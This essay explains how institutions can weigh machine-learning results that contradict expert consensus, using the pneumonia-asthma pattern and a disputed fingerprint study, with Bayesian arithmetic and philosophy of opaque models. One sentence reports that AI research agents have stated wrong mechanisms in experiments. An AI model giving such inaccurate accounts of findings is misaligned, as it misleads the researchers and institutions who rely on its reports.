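# How institutions should vet machine-learning findings that contradict expert consensus

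## What it means for a machine-learning finding to contradict experts

In machine learning, a computer program derives a rule for prediction from examples instead of following a rule that a person wrote. The resulting program is called a model. Doctors use models to read scans and estimate a patient's risk, and forensic scientists use them to compare traces. Most models do what specialists already thought possible, but faster or more cheaply. Occasionally, a model scores well on a task that specialists call impossible or finds a pattern that contradicts what the field teaches. One example is a fingerprint study that forensic reviewers rejected. A much older example is the finding that people with asthma were less likely than other patients to die of pneumonia.

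An expert consensus is a claim that most qualified people in a field accept, whether someone tested it or the field simply inherited it. A contrary finding is a result from a machine-learning model that conflicts with a consensus, or that somebody says conflicts with it. The people who must rule on such a finding often know little about machine learning, and the evidence they have is usually a model score that looks good. An editor has to decide whether to publish the finding, a funder whether to pay for the next study, a judge whether to admit it as evidence, and a hospital whether to change anyone's care because of it.

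### Training and testing a model

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) shows the ordinary procedure for training and testing a model. It used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma, and a label, the outcome to predict, which was whether the patient died in hospital. The researchers set aside a random 4,352 patients, about 30%, and used the other 9,847 to train models with eight methods. During training, a method typically adjusts the numbers inside its model until the predictions fit the known labels. A flexible model can do this by more or less memorising its cases, so a good fit to them proves little. The researchers therefore tested the finished models on the patients they had set aside,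 which is called a held-out test.

Those 4,352 patients still came from the same hospitals in the same years, with the same care and record-keeping practices. External validation is a harder test because the data come from other people, another place or another procedure. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women who enrolled between 2015 and 2019.

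ADNEX scored an AUROC of 0.91 in that later study. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Of the 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 a benign one, which makes 199,640 possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one without. The model gave the higher risk to the woman with cancer in about 91% of those pairs. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though the model's recommendation would then be against advanced surgery for women at extremely high risk. They add that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

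A model can also score highly because of a confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the label that can produce a misleading association between them. Age could be a confounder in the asthma case. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014) found in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* that pneumonia patients with asthma were on average nine years younger than those without, and younger people die of pneumonia less often whether or not they have asthma.

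A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the claim. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder, more realistic conditions. For example, a skin-cancer model may respond to the ink a surgeon used to mark a suspicious mole. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists such markings, chest drains, scanner manufacturers and the letters that label left and right on an X-ray. Some cues are too faint for a person to see.

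Data leakage occurs when a model is built or tested with information it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs to treat it. Leakage can be much less obvious, and it comes in several types. Cooper and colleagues had a mild case in their paper. For one of the eight models, earlier researchers had chosen promising inputs using data from all 14,199 patients, including the test cases. Two other models used the same inputs. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this could bias the test results.

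The categories of leakage and shortcuts overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan classify it as leakage when a pneumonia model does well on X-rays from one hospital but badly on those from another, because the test images did not represent the patients the claim was about. Other researchers classify the same result as a shortcut.

### Three claims behind one score

People use a model's high score to support at least three different claims, and much of the confusion over findings that contradict experts comes from treating them as interchangeable. The prediction claim is that a model can predict the label from the inputs in this dataset. The signal claim is that the pattern exists in the patients or fingers being studied and does not come from how the records were assembled. The causal claim is that the pattern reflects a cause that somebody can act on.

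A clean held-out test supports little beyond the claim that a model predicts well. The headline score does not show what evidence the model used, according to *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026). Splitting the data randomly does not solve this problem, because any shortcut ends up in both the training and test sets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same accidental correlations as training data, so the score stays high even when the model relies on them.

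External validation is better evidence for the signal claim, because one hospital's quirks are often absent at another. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a limit to this evidence. Suppose one model reads a genuine feature and another reads a stand-in for it, and both features agree with the label in every population that anyone can test. The models then make identical predictions and have identical validation records, so no check that relies on those records can tell them apart. This is an extreme case, but it matters more for contrary findings than for ordinary ones, because the experts believe that no genuine feature exists and will explain the finding by a stand-in.

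Critics can be too quick to attribute a finding to a shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, distinguishes shortcuts from accidental correlations that are present in the data but that the model doesn't rely on. It cites an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a large model for pathology slides. The hospital a slide came from could be identified from UNI's internal representation of the slide with an AUROC of 0.948. When Zhang altered the representation to remove the hospital information, that AUROC fell to 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The diagnosis therefore hardly depended on the hospital information. Showing that a shortcut was available raises a fair question about a finding but does not by itself refute it.

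The causal claim needs yet another kind of evidence, because acting on a prediction changes the conditions the model learned from. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model is accurate, and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients it would have helped, and they now die earlier than before. This widens the survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours, and the model's AUROC stays the same or improves.

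The paper formalizes this. It calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC under the new treatment policy is at least as high as under the old one, and harmful if some group of patients does worse under the new policy. It then proves that a model can be both. The conditions for harm do not include accuracy on past data, even in external validation. The proof covers a simplified setting, with a single yes-or-no feature and a past in which doctors treated either everyone or no one. Simulations in the paper suggest that ordinary treatment effects are enough to make a model both self-fulfilling and harmful, but they do not show how often this happens in hospitals.

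### Pneumonia and asthma

The pneumonia project's researchers wanted to identify patients at such low risk that doctors could safely treat them at home, which would save money and which most patients would prefer. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains one of their methods, a program that produced readable if-then rules. Neither that paper nor the one by Cooper and colleagues mentions what became the project's best-known result. Rich Caruana, a member of the original team, reported it two decades later.

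According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), the program learned the rule that a pneumonia patient with a history of asthma has a lower risk of dying. Any doctor would find this backwards. The explanation the paper gives is that hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. None of the 46 inputs recorded treatment, so the models had no way to separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the care. (Statisticians would call the care a mediator here, a step on the path from asthma to survival, and keep "confounder" for a factor such as age that lies behind both.)

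The prediction claim held up. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, found the same pattern in the 1990s, and so did a newer type of model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the 14,199 patients for their 2015 paper. The newer model also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

The signal claim has more support than the usual account suggests. In *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality*, Zein and Erzurum (2017) analysed American hospital records from 2012 for patients with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar factors, they found that the odds of dying in hospital were 59% lower for the 23,386 patients with asthma than for the 203,603 without. But Terraneo and colleagues found about the same mortality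 in patients with and without asthma, though only 139 of their 4,079 patients had asthma.

The later data also make it doubtful that intensive care is the whole explanation. In Zein and Erzurum's records, the patients with asthma were somewhat less likely to go to intensive care, and the authors suspect that an already active immune system clears infections faster. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied people with severe sepsis, all in intensive care, and there too patients with stable asthma had a lower risk of death within 28 days (hazard ratio 0.65). Practice in 2012 may have differed from practice in 1988, so none of this refutes Caruana's account of the original records.

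The hospitals would have acted on the causal claim, and that claim failed. To send a low-risk patient home, a doctor would have to believe that patients who rarely die in hospital would also rarely die at home. Cooper and colleagues state this assumption and admit that their data could not test it, because every patient in the database was an inpatient. For asthma the assumption looks plainly dangerous, since the hospital care may be what kept the risk low. The rival explanations do not support the assumption either. Even if asthma does prime the immune system, the evidence for that also comes from hospital patients.

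### The two errors an institution can make

An institution can err by accepting a false finding or rejecting a true one, and the asthma pattern could lead to either error. A hospital that accepted the causal claim would have sent home people who needed intensive treatment, and some of them would probably have died. A researcher who dismissed the whole pattern as an artefact would have rejected a true finding if Zein and Erzurum are right, and would have closed off work that the two hope could lead to sepsis treatments for people without asthma.

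False rejections are harder to notice, since nobody counts the patients whom a discarded model would have helped. The pneumonia team's results give a rough measure of how much accuracy it lost by being cautious. It dropped its neural networks, the most accurate models it had, because nobody could inspect them. The researchers knew how to repair the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might have learned something similar about, say, pregnant women, and that no one would find out until patients came to harm. On one dataset, the simpler model had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.86 for a network. Given a patient who died and one who survived, the simpler model ranked the pair wrongly 23 times in 100, and the network 14 times. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the difference in AUROC was only about 0.02.

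Accepting a false finding does visible harm, and in science the error can spread. Kapoor and Narayanan cite earlier research in which papers that failed to replicate were cited more than papers that replicated. A journal can print a correction, but a court or hospital that has acted on a false finding may be unable to undo the result.

Reducing one error generally increases the other, and Ambrosino and colleagues measured this tradeoff. They set how many times worse it was for their program to label a patient low-risk who then died than to label a patient high-risk who survived. When the two mistakes counted equally, the program was right 90% of the time, but it labeled 98.9% of the test patients low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When the first mistake counted 30 times as much, the low-risk group included only 15 of the patients who died, but the number of survivors wrongly labeled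 high-risk rose from 18 to 2,395, and accuracy fell to 45%. The second version met the clinicians' standard that about 99% of the low-risk group survive.

The right ratio and the claim at stake both depend on the decision. An editor could reasonably publish the asthma association as a fact about hospital records while a hospital refused to use it as a reason to discharge anyone. The hospital could also test the model rather than trust it or discard it outright. Cooper and colleagues thought it would be unethical to assign pneumonia patients to home or hospital at random, so they suggested randomising the doctors instead. Some doctors would see the model's predictions and others would not, and the researchers would compare deaths, serious complications and the number of patients treated at home.

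## How much evidence should overturn a consensus

Until someone runs such a trial, an institution has little more than the model's score and the experts' objection, and it has to decide how far the score should move it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the arithmetic. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them where they were. (Odds of 1 to 19 are the same as a probability of 5%.)

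For most contrary findings, the disputed claim is the signal claim, that the pattern exists in the patients or fingers themselves. People rarely argue about the top half of the ratio, the probability of a good score if the claim is true, because a competent model will usually score well when there is a strong pattern to find. The bottom half, the probability of a good score if the claim is false, is harder to estimate. In a large test, such a score is more likely to come from leakage or a shortcut than from luck, so its probability depends on how common those flaws are in similar studies. Surveys of published research give only rough rates for leakage.

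A p-value does not measure how strongly a model's result counts against the consensus. It is the chance that the model would score at least this well if the inputs and the label had no connection in the data. A leak or a shortcut is such a connection, so it can produce a tiny p-value. Testing more patients from the same hospital shrinks the p-value further without making a shortcut any less likely.

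### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule works. Suppose the experts' view leaves a 5% chance that a pattern exists in some set of scans. A model has an 80% chance of scoring highly if the pattern exists and a 30% chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7, so a high score raises the probability that the pattern exists from 5% to about 12%. Of 1,000 claims like this one, 50 would be true and 950 false. High scores would go to 40 of the true claims and 285 of the false ones, so only 40 of the 325 high scores, or about 12%, would belong to true claims.

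The result depends heavily on the 0.3. The same score would raise belief to 46% in a field so careful that only 5% of false claims scored highly, but to only 7% in a field where 60% of them did.

Suppose critics suspect that the model is detecting which scanner was used, because sick patients were scanned on one machine and healthy volunteers on another. The researchers collect new scans in which both groups used the same machine. A true claim has a 0.7 chance of passing this test, and a false claim that passed the first test has a 0.05 chance. That leaves 28 true claims and about 14 false ones, so belief rises to about 66%. If the model had failed, belief would have fallen to about 4%, slightly below where it started.

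Suppose instead that the new scans come from a second hospital that also used one machine for the sick and another for the healthy. Most of the false claims that passed the first test did so because of the scanner, so each false claim now has a 0.6 chance of passing again. That leaves 28 true claims and 171 false ones, and belief rises only to about 14%. Treating the second hospital as independent evidence, as strong as the first score, would have given 27%. It would take about 17 tests this weak to equal the one that removed the scanner difference, even if each counted as much as the last.

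| Belief before any test | After the high score | After a second test that removes the flaw | After a second test that shares the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 27% | 3% |
| 5% | 12% | 66% | 14% |
| 20% | 40% | 90% | 44% |

Real tests fall between these two extremes. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026), a paper on AI systems for research, points out that two simulations can share the same assumptions and that a replication can reuse the original protocol and analysis. It recommends that reports state what differed between two tests (the data, instrument, institution, analysis) instead of counting the tests.

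### When a consensus deserves a strong prior

The starting belief, or prior, matters as much as the tests do. With a prior of 1%, even the good second test leaves the claim more likely false than true. An institution that takes its prior from the experts therefore needs some idea of how likely they are to be right when they agree.

Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that outsiders who cannot check a claim themselves may infer it from the experts' agreement when shared knowledge best explains that agreement. But the experts may instead be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a broken watch. They may share a bias or face misleading evidence, with little chance of correcting the error. They may also agree in public for reasons unrelated to the truth. Miller's example is a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation, in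 which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

Miller proposes three conditions that together favour knowledge as the explanation for a consensus: the experts share standards of evidence and basic concepts, several different lines of evidence appear to agree, and the group is socially diverse. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

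The condition about lines of evidence is probably the most useful one for contrary findings. A consensus that some pattern does not exist may rest on measurements that would have revealed it, only on specialists having looked and seen nothing, or on no search at all. The second case is a single line of evidence that a more sensitive instrument could overturn. These cases deserve very different priors, and an editor can find out which applies by asking the objecting experts for the studies behind their view.

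Miller's *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts* examines the litigation over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that plaintiffs blamed for birth defects. The courts relied partly on a scientific consensus that the drug was safe. Miller argues that this consensus was not based on knowledge and that the courts had no good reason to defer to it. Bendectin may still have been safe, since a consensus can be true without meeting Miller's conditions for being based on knowledge.

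Medical researchers have made a rough count of how often established practices fail when tested. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed the 2,044 original articles that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010, of which 363 tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40.2%) found the practice no better than a lesser treatment, which they call a reversal. Another 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed the practice, and the other 79 were inconclusive. A follow-up, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019), found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, and among the 1,644 that tested established ones, the share was 24%.

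The 40% and 24% figures don't measure how much of medical consensus is wrong, because researchers have more reason to run trials of practices they already doubt. Editors' choices about what to publish could also have affected the 2019 review's list, as its researchers acknowledge. The review counted a trial as negative if the practice showed no statistically significant advantage, so the list may include some practices with small real benefits. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109. The researchers found no systematic review for the other 78.

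How these practices became standard is more informative than the rate. John Ioannidis, a critic of weak medical evidence, told Ipaktchian (2012) that doctors had adopted many of them long ago on thin evidence or none. The 2019 review also mentions practices based on biological plausibility or non-randomised studies. Institutions should give a consensus with that history a weaker prior than one that has survived trials.

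Still, the reversals give contrary findings only limited support. In most of them, experts had believed in a benefit that did not exist. Contrary findings are often claims that something exists when experts say it does not, so in that respect they resemble the failed practices more than the trials that exposed them. Lower confidence in the experts also makes every alternative to their view more likely, and a particular model's claim is only one of those alternatives.

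### Whether an unexplained model can count as evidence

The calculation so far ignores how the model works, which often nobody knows. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, by which a process is opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that matter for justifying the result. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites Boge's further distinction between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it learns. The second kind of opacity is more serious for a contrary finding, because the critics' complaint is that the model may have learned features of the scanner.

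Durán and Formanek think that a reliable process is enough to justify believing a computed result. Nobody can check every step of a large computation, so if scientists had to do so, they could not believe most of their computed results. The argument adapts philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism and identify four sources of reliability: checks of the program against its mathematics and of its results against the world, agreement among differently built models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They rank expert knowledge low because it can be idiosyncratic. Unlike Goldman, they also ask researchers to justify the checks themselves, and they admit that they cannot say where that chain of justification ends. *Who is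 afraid of black box algorithms* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the view to medical AI, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to machine learning in general.

The reliabilist argument is persuasive when a model has a long record on similar cases. A model behind a contrary finding seldom has such a record, and it is unclear which process should be judged for reliability. If the process is "believe in the pattern whenever a model scores highly", it is right 40 times in 325 in the illustrative calculation, and a reliabilist should reject it. If the process also includes the test with a single scanner, it is right about two times in three. An institution that accepts reliabilism therefore still has to ask which flaws a test could have caught.

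Computational reliabilism also doesn't settle whether being right two times in three is good enough. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) object that it sets no threshold for "reliable", and they argue that the threshold should depend on the moral stakes. They add that reliability is a property of the person and the machine together. When a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%", a newcomer may be certain it is a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits stays cautious. Most users cannot make that judgement alone, so they want institutions to certify systems for users.

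Another defence of opaque models limits their use. Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, proposes that scientists use them in the context of discovery, where people come up with hypotheses, but not in the context of justification, where people show that a hypothesis is true. Knot theory provides a clear example. Mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry, and its accuracy was about 0.78. They worked out which three inputs mattered most, guessed a formula, found knots that violated it, corrected it and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't use the network, so the network's opacity cannot weaken the theorem.

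The mathematicians could check their formula without the network, but few contrary findings are so easy to separate from the model. When a model reports a pattern in scans that no person can see, it may be the only instrument that detects the pattern. If so, every later test relies on the model's output as evidence. Following up suggestions also costs money. A funder who pursued every high score in the illustrative calculation would spend seven-eighths of the budget on false claims. A write-up can also present a suggestion as evidence, and in experiments AI research agents have stated wrong mechanisms.

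Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the problem to worry about is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it represents, rather than opacity. Sullivan's example is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though being in a local minority isn't enough to make a coin move. Anyone can follow the rule, but at first it explained no actual city, because nobody had shown that people move house for such reasons. Tests many years later provided some limited evidence that they do. An opaque model can overcome link uncertainty through the same kind of evidence.

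This advice is useful to reviewers because it directs their effort away from the network's internals and towards evidence about patients. But Sullivan says that the kind and amount of evidence will vary with the case, and contrary findings are difficult because they contradict the established theory that often supplies the link. The link then has to come from new experiments. Sullivan also argues, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that when mistakes would do more harm, models need both stricter external validation and more transparency.

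Sullivan compares machine-learning models with toy models such as Schelling's. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) replies by treating machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe observed regularities without deriving them from a deeper theory. If Jensen is right, a model fitted to hospital records is connected to those hospitals from the start, and the open question is how far the regularity it describes extends.

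The case for requiring a mechanism is strongest when institutions want to apply a finding beyond the conditions sampled in validation. They then need to know what produces the pattern and whether that cause will still be present. The asthma rule could have passed validation in hospital after hospital and still have been deadly for patients sent home because of it.

Nick Oh and Helen Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that explaining a model does not reveal the mechanism of the phenomenon either. Reliability checks compare the model's predictions with outcomes, and explanation checks compare the explanation with the model. Neither examines how the phenomenon works, so even perfect results on both would not show that the model and the phenomenon work in the same way. Showing that takes independent theory, evidence from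 systems whose workings are already known, or experiments on the phenomenon. Oh and Jin therefore accept the reliabilist view for prediction but reject it for claims about mechanism. Even when a model is used only to suggest hypotheses, they count a feature it relies on as a serious candidate only if the feature fits prior theory, agrees with outside evidence or can be tested.

A reliabilist can answer that nobody needs a mechanism if they can test the claim directly in the new conditions. A randomised trial of home treatment would show whether low-risk patients are safe at home, whatever the reason. The medical reversals support this answer, since some of the failed practices had a plausible mechanism. The asthma finding has two candidate mechanisms, intensive care and a primed immune system, and a doctor who picked the wrong one could confidently extend the finding in the wrong direction.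 Requiring a mechanism is therefore too strict as a general rule. It is reasonable where a direct test is impossible or unethical, but the mechanism then needs its own experimental support.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Much of this dispute eases when people ask which version of a finding the evidence supports, instead of whether to accept the finding. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) turns this idea into a procedure with seven ordered levels, based on the view that evidence justifies asserting some claims and not others.

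| Level | What researchers may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | AI has proposed a possible mechanism or candidate | It is plausible and fits the literature |
| L1 | A model or simulation supports it | Computational tests, including checks for leakage |
| L2 | It holds in this experimental system | A controlled experiment |
| L3 | Independent data support it | Another cohort, laboratory or dataset |
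| L4 | The mechanism holds up under intervention | Experiments that alter the supposed cause, with negative controls |
| L5 | It holds across conditions, within stated limits | Replication in several settings |
| L6 | It can support a drug, material or engineering use | Safety, efficacy, external validation and limits on use |

When a claim exceeds its evidence, researchers can collect more evidence or weaken the claim. Li applies this to A-Lab, a robotic laboratory widely credited with discovering 43 new materials. After a correction to the published work, Li claims only that A-Lab demonstrated an automated way to make and analyse target compounds. Showing that any of these compounds is a new material requires correct identification, a search of existing databases and independent review. Li would hold titles, figures and press releases to the same standard, because a paper can imply more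 than its evidence supports even when every sentence in it is defensible.

The ladder would help an institution separate three claims about the asthma pattern. "In hospital records, patients with asthma die less often" has some support at L3, though the studies disagree. "Asthma protects against death from pneumonia" needs L4 evidence, which nobody has supplied. "Doctors can treat these patients at home" needs L6 evidence.

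Li's framework is conceptual, and Li reports no trial of it with editors or regulators. It also has a gap as a guide to contrary findings. A second dataset with the same scanner problem would appear to satisfy L3, yet in the illustrative calculation it left belief at 14%. A claim that began at even odds would have reached 76% on the same evidence. Li does list independence among the dimensions of support, and expects each field to set its own thresholds. A field could therefore require, for any claim that contradicts a well-tested consensus, that the L3 data be free of the particular flaw the critics suspect.

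Yang and colleagues also want larger claims to require more evidence. They ask researchers to record in advance, where feasible, predictions that distinguish the rival explanations. For example, if intensive care fully explained the asthma pattern, the advantage should disappear when all the patients compared are in intensive care, but it persisted in the sepsis study.

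## The fingerprint study that forensic reviewers rejected

In January 2024 *Science Advances* published a finding that a forensics journal had turned down as impossible. In *Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning*, Guo, Ray and colleagues (2024) trained a model to judge whether prints from two different fingers, such as a left thumb and a right little finger, came from the same person. It was right about three times in four. This result does not imply that fingerprints are not unique, although many journalists took it to mean that.

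Examiners compare two fingerprints by their general pattern (loop, whorl or arch) and then by their minutiae, the points where a skin ridge ends or forks. This method can match prints only if they come from the same finger, so an examiner cannot connect a burglar's right index print at one house to the same burglar's left thumb print at another.

Gabe Guo, the lead author, was a Columbia University undergraduate with no background in forensics. In an interview for Science Friday's *Is Each Fingerprint On Your Hand Unique?* (2024), Guo said the project began in a chat with Wenyao Xu, a professor at the University at Buffalo, during the Covid pandemic. Xu had asked whether a person's ten fingerprints must have something in common, since they grow from the same DNA.

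### How the model compares two prints

The model is a twin network, meaning the same neural network processes both images. It turns each print into a vector of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. The distance between the two vectors measures how different the prints are. If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the model predicts that the prints belong to one person.

Guo and colleagues trained the network on triplets. Each triplet holds a reference print *a*, another print *p* from the same person, and a print *n* from somebody else. With *d* for distance, the training procedure tries to minimise

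L(a, p, n) = max{d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2, 0}

The penalty disappears once the stranger's print is at least 0.2 further from the reference than the same person's print. If the same person's print is at a distance of 0.9 and the stranger's is at 1.0, the penalty is 0.1, and training adjusts the network to move the same person's print closer to the reference and the stranger's further away. If the stranger's print is at 1.2 instead, the penalty is zero and the triplet does not change the network.

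The researchers first trained the network on 525,000 synthetic prints from 35,000 invented people. Each invented person had only one finger, so the network could learn what ridges look like but not how one person's fingers resemble each other. They then trained it on 53,315 real prints from 927 people and used 5,819 prints from another 114 people to decide when to stop.

The researchers tested the model on fingerprints from 133 people who were not in its training data. Of these, 90 came from SD300 and 20 from SD302, two collections published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that had also supplied training data. The other 23 came from SD301, a NIST collection that the researchers had not used for training. Half of the test pairs were fingerprints from the same person and half were from two different people, so guessing would score 50%.

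The 77% accuracy for a single pair appears in Columbia's announcement, *AI Discovers That Not Every Fingerprint Is Unique* (Evarts, 2024). Guo told Communications of the ACM that the figure was 85% (*Automating Detective Work*), and the BBC's *Our fingerprints may not be unique, claims AI* reported 75–90%. The paper's main measure is AUROC, which was well above 0.5 for every pairing of fingers, including fingers on opposite hands. The scores were lower on SD301 than on the other two collections, as one would expect of data from a separate experiment.

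### What the checks rule out

Each scanner leaves its own texture and background, so a network could match two images by device without using the ridges. The researchers therefore required the two prints in every test pair to come from different sampling events. For SD301 and SD302 this meant different devices, so a shared sensor cannot explain the result there. For the 90 of 133 test people from SD300, which consists of images from fingerprint cards, it meant only a different type of impression, rolled or pressed flat. A person's rolled and flat prints may well be on the same card, so ink or paper could still link them.

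Some of the people in SD301, which NIST had collected as a trial run for SD302, might also have been in the model's training data. Guo and colleagues asked NIST's project leader, who thought an overlap highly unlikely. They still ran NIST's own matching software, found one person in both collections, and removed that person from the test. This removed one form of leakage, and it shows why an assurance from the people who collected the data can't replace a check. SD301 is still a fairly easy external test, because the same agency collected both sets in the same state for the same project.

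The researchers then removed information from the images, retraining and retesting the network on SD302 each time. Binarised images, which are pure black and white, worked almost as well as the originals, so brightness and background noise are unlikely explanations. Guo and colleagues also consider finger pressure unlikely, but this test alone cannot exclude it, because pressing harder widens the ridges and a black-and-white image still shows their width.

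Ridge-orientation maps deal with that problem. They keep only the direction of the ridges at each point, and the network also did almost as well with them as with full images. Most of the resemblance therefore seems to lie in how the ridges flow, especially near the centre of the print. An artefact could remain, because an orientation map would preserve any habitual angle at which people lay their fingers on a scanner. The researchers rotated training images at random, which should discourage the network from using that angle.

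Given maps showing only the minutiae, the network did barely better than guessing. The researchers reason that minutiae are peculiar to a single finger, which makes them excellent for recognising that finger and nearly useless for recognising the same person's other fingers. This would also explain how examiners could study minutiae for a century without seeing the resemblance. But the result depends on the network being able to read such maps, which are little more than scattered dots.

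Together, these checks make a scanner shortcut improbable and give the signal claim better support than most contrary findings have, but they do not fully explain the result. Guo told Prisco, in *Are fingerprints unique?*, that the team had "a rigorous explanation", but the project's supervisor, the Columbia engineer Hod Lipson, told the BBC, "We don't know for sure how the AI does it."

The paper's abstract overstates the strength of the statistical evidence. It reports "above 99.99% confidence", a figure from t tests comparing the average distance between same-person pairs with the average distance between different-person pairs. These tests treat every pair as independent evidence, but SD301 has 3,170 prints from 23 people, or about 138 per person and roughly 14 per finger. One person whose fingers happen to look very alike therefore contributes many pairs, which makes the p-value too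 small.

A safer analysis would compute one average per person and compare people. The basic finding would probably still hold. If the averages for just 14 people all pointed in the expected direction, a simple sign test would give a p-value below 1 in 10,000. The size of the effect is much less certain, because testing another 20 or 23 people could noticeably raise or lower the accuracy. In exploratory tests by sex and race, the model sometimes did slightly better on the group it had trained on. The researchers warn that police use could cause some groups to be falsely investigated more often.

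The obvious remedy is to test new people, and one follow-up has done so. *Bi-Encoder Contrastive Learning for Fingerprint and Iris Biometrics* (So, Lis and colleagues, 2025) used about 100,000 prints from 274 people in a collection by West Virginia University and Clarkson University. It again found that prints from one person's different fingers resemble each other, though with a lower AUROC than the best in the original study. Each person was in only one of the training, validation and test groups, which left about 27 people for the test. The paper does not describe a rule that paired prints had to come from different sensors, so the scanner explanation is again possible for this dataset. Lipson and Judah Goldfeder co-wrote both papers. As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication.

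### Rejection, appeal and acceptance

According to Evarts, the team first sent its results to a well-established forensics journal, which rejected them a few months later. The anonymous reviewer and the editor argued that "It is well known that every fingerprint is unique" and that therefore nobody could detect similarities even between prints from the same person.

The premise may be true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Every human face is different too, and people still spot brothers and sisters. A reviewer who doubted the result had better questions available, such as whether the SD300 pairs shared a card or whether the t tests counted people or pairs. Any of those could have led to a new analysis. No analysis could have answered the objection that the journal gave, because it ruled out the result before looking at the data. (One anecdote cannot show how often reviewers do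 this, a question that researchers have studied systematically.)

The team added data and submitted the paper to a more general journal, which also rejected it. Lipson appealed, and *Science Advances* eventually accepted the paper. Accounts differ on which journal issued the second rejection. *Forensic Magazine*'s "AI Matches Fingerprints from Different Fingers to the Same Person" names *Science Advances*. *Courthouse News* describes the second journal as undisclosed and reports that *Science Advances* accepted the paper after nine months. *Communications of the ACM* mentions only one rejection, which the same journal reversed after the appeal. *Forensic Magazine*'s version fits best, since an appeal to one journal would hardly lead to acceptance at another. It is also consistent with the dates printed on the paper, which show that *Science Advances* received the manuscript on 29 March 2023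 and accepted it on 15 December.

All of this comes from the study's side, which won the dispute. None of the accounts identifies the forensics journal or includes its full review, and the reviewer may have had other reasons for objecting.

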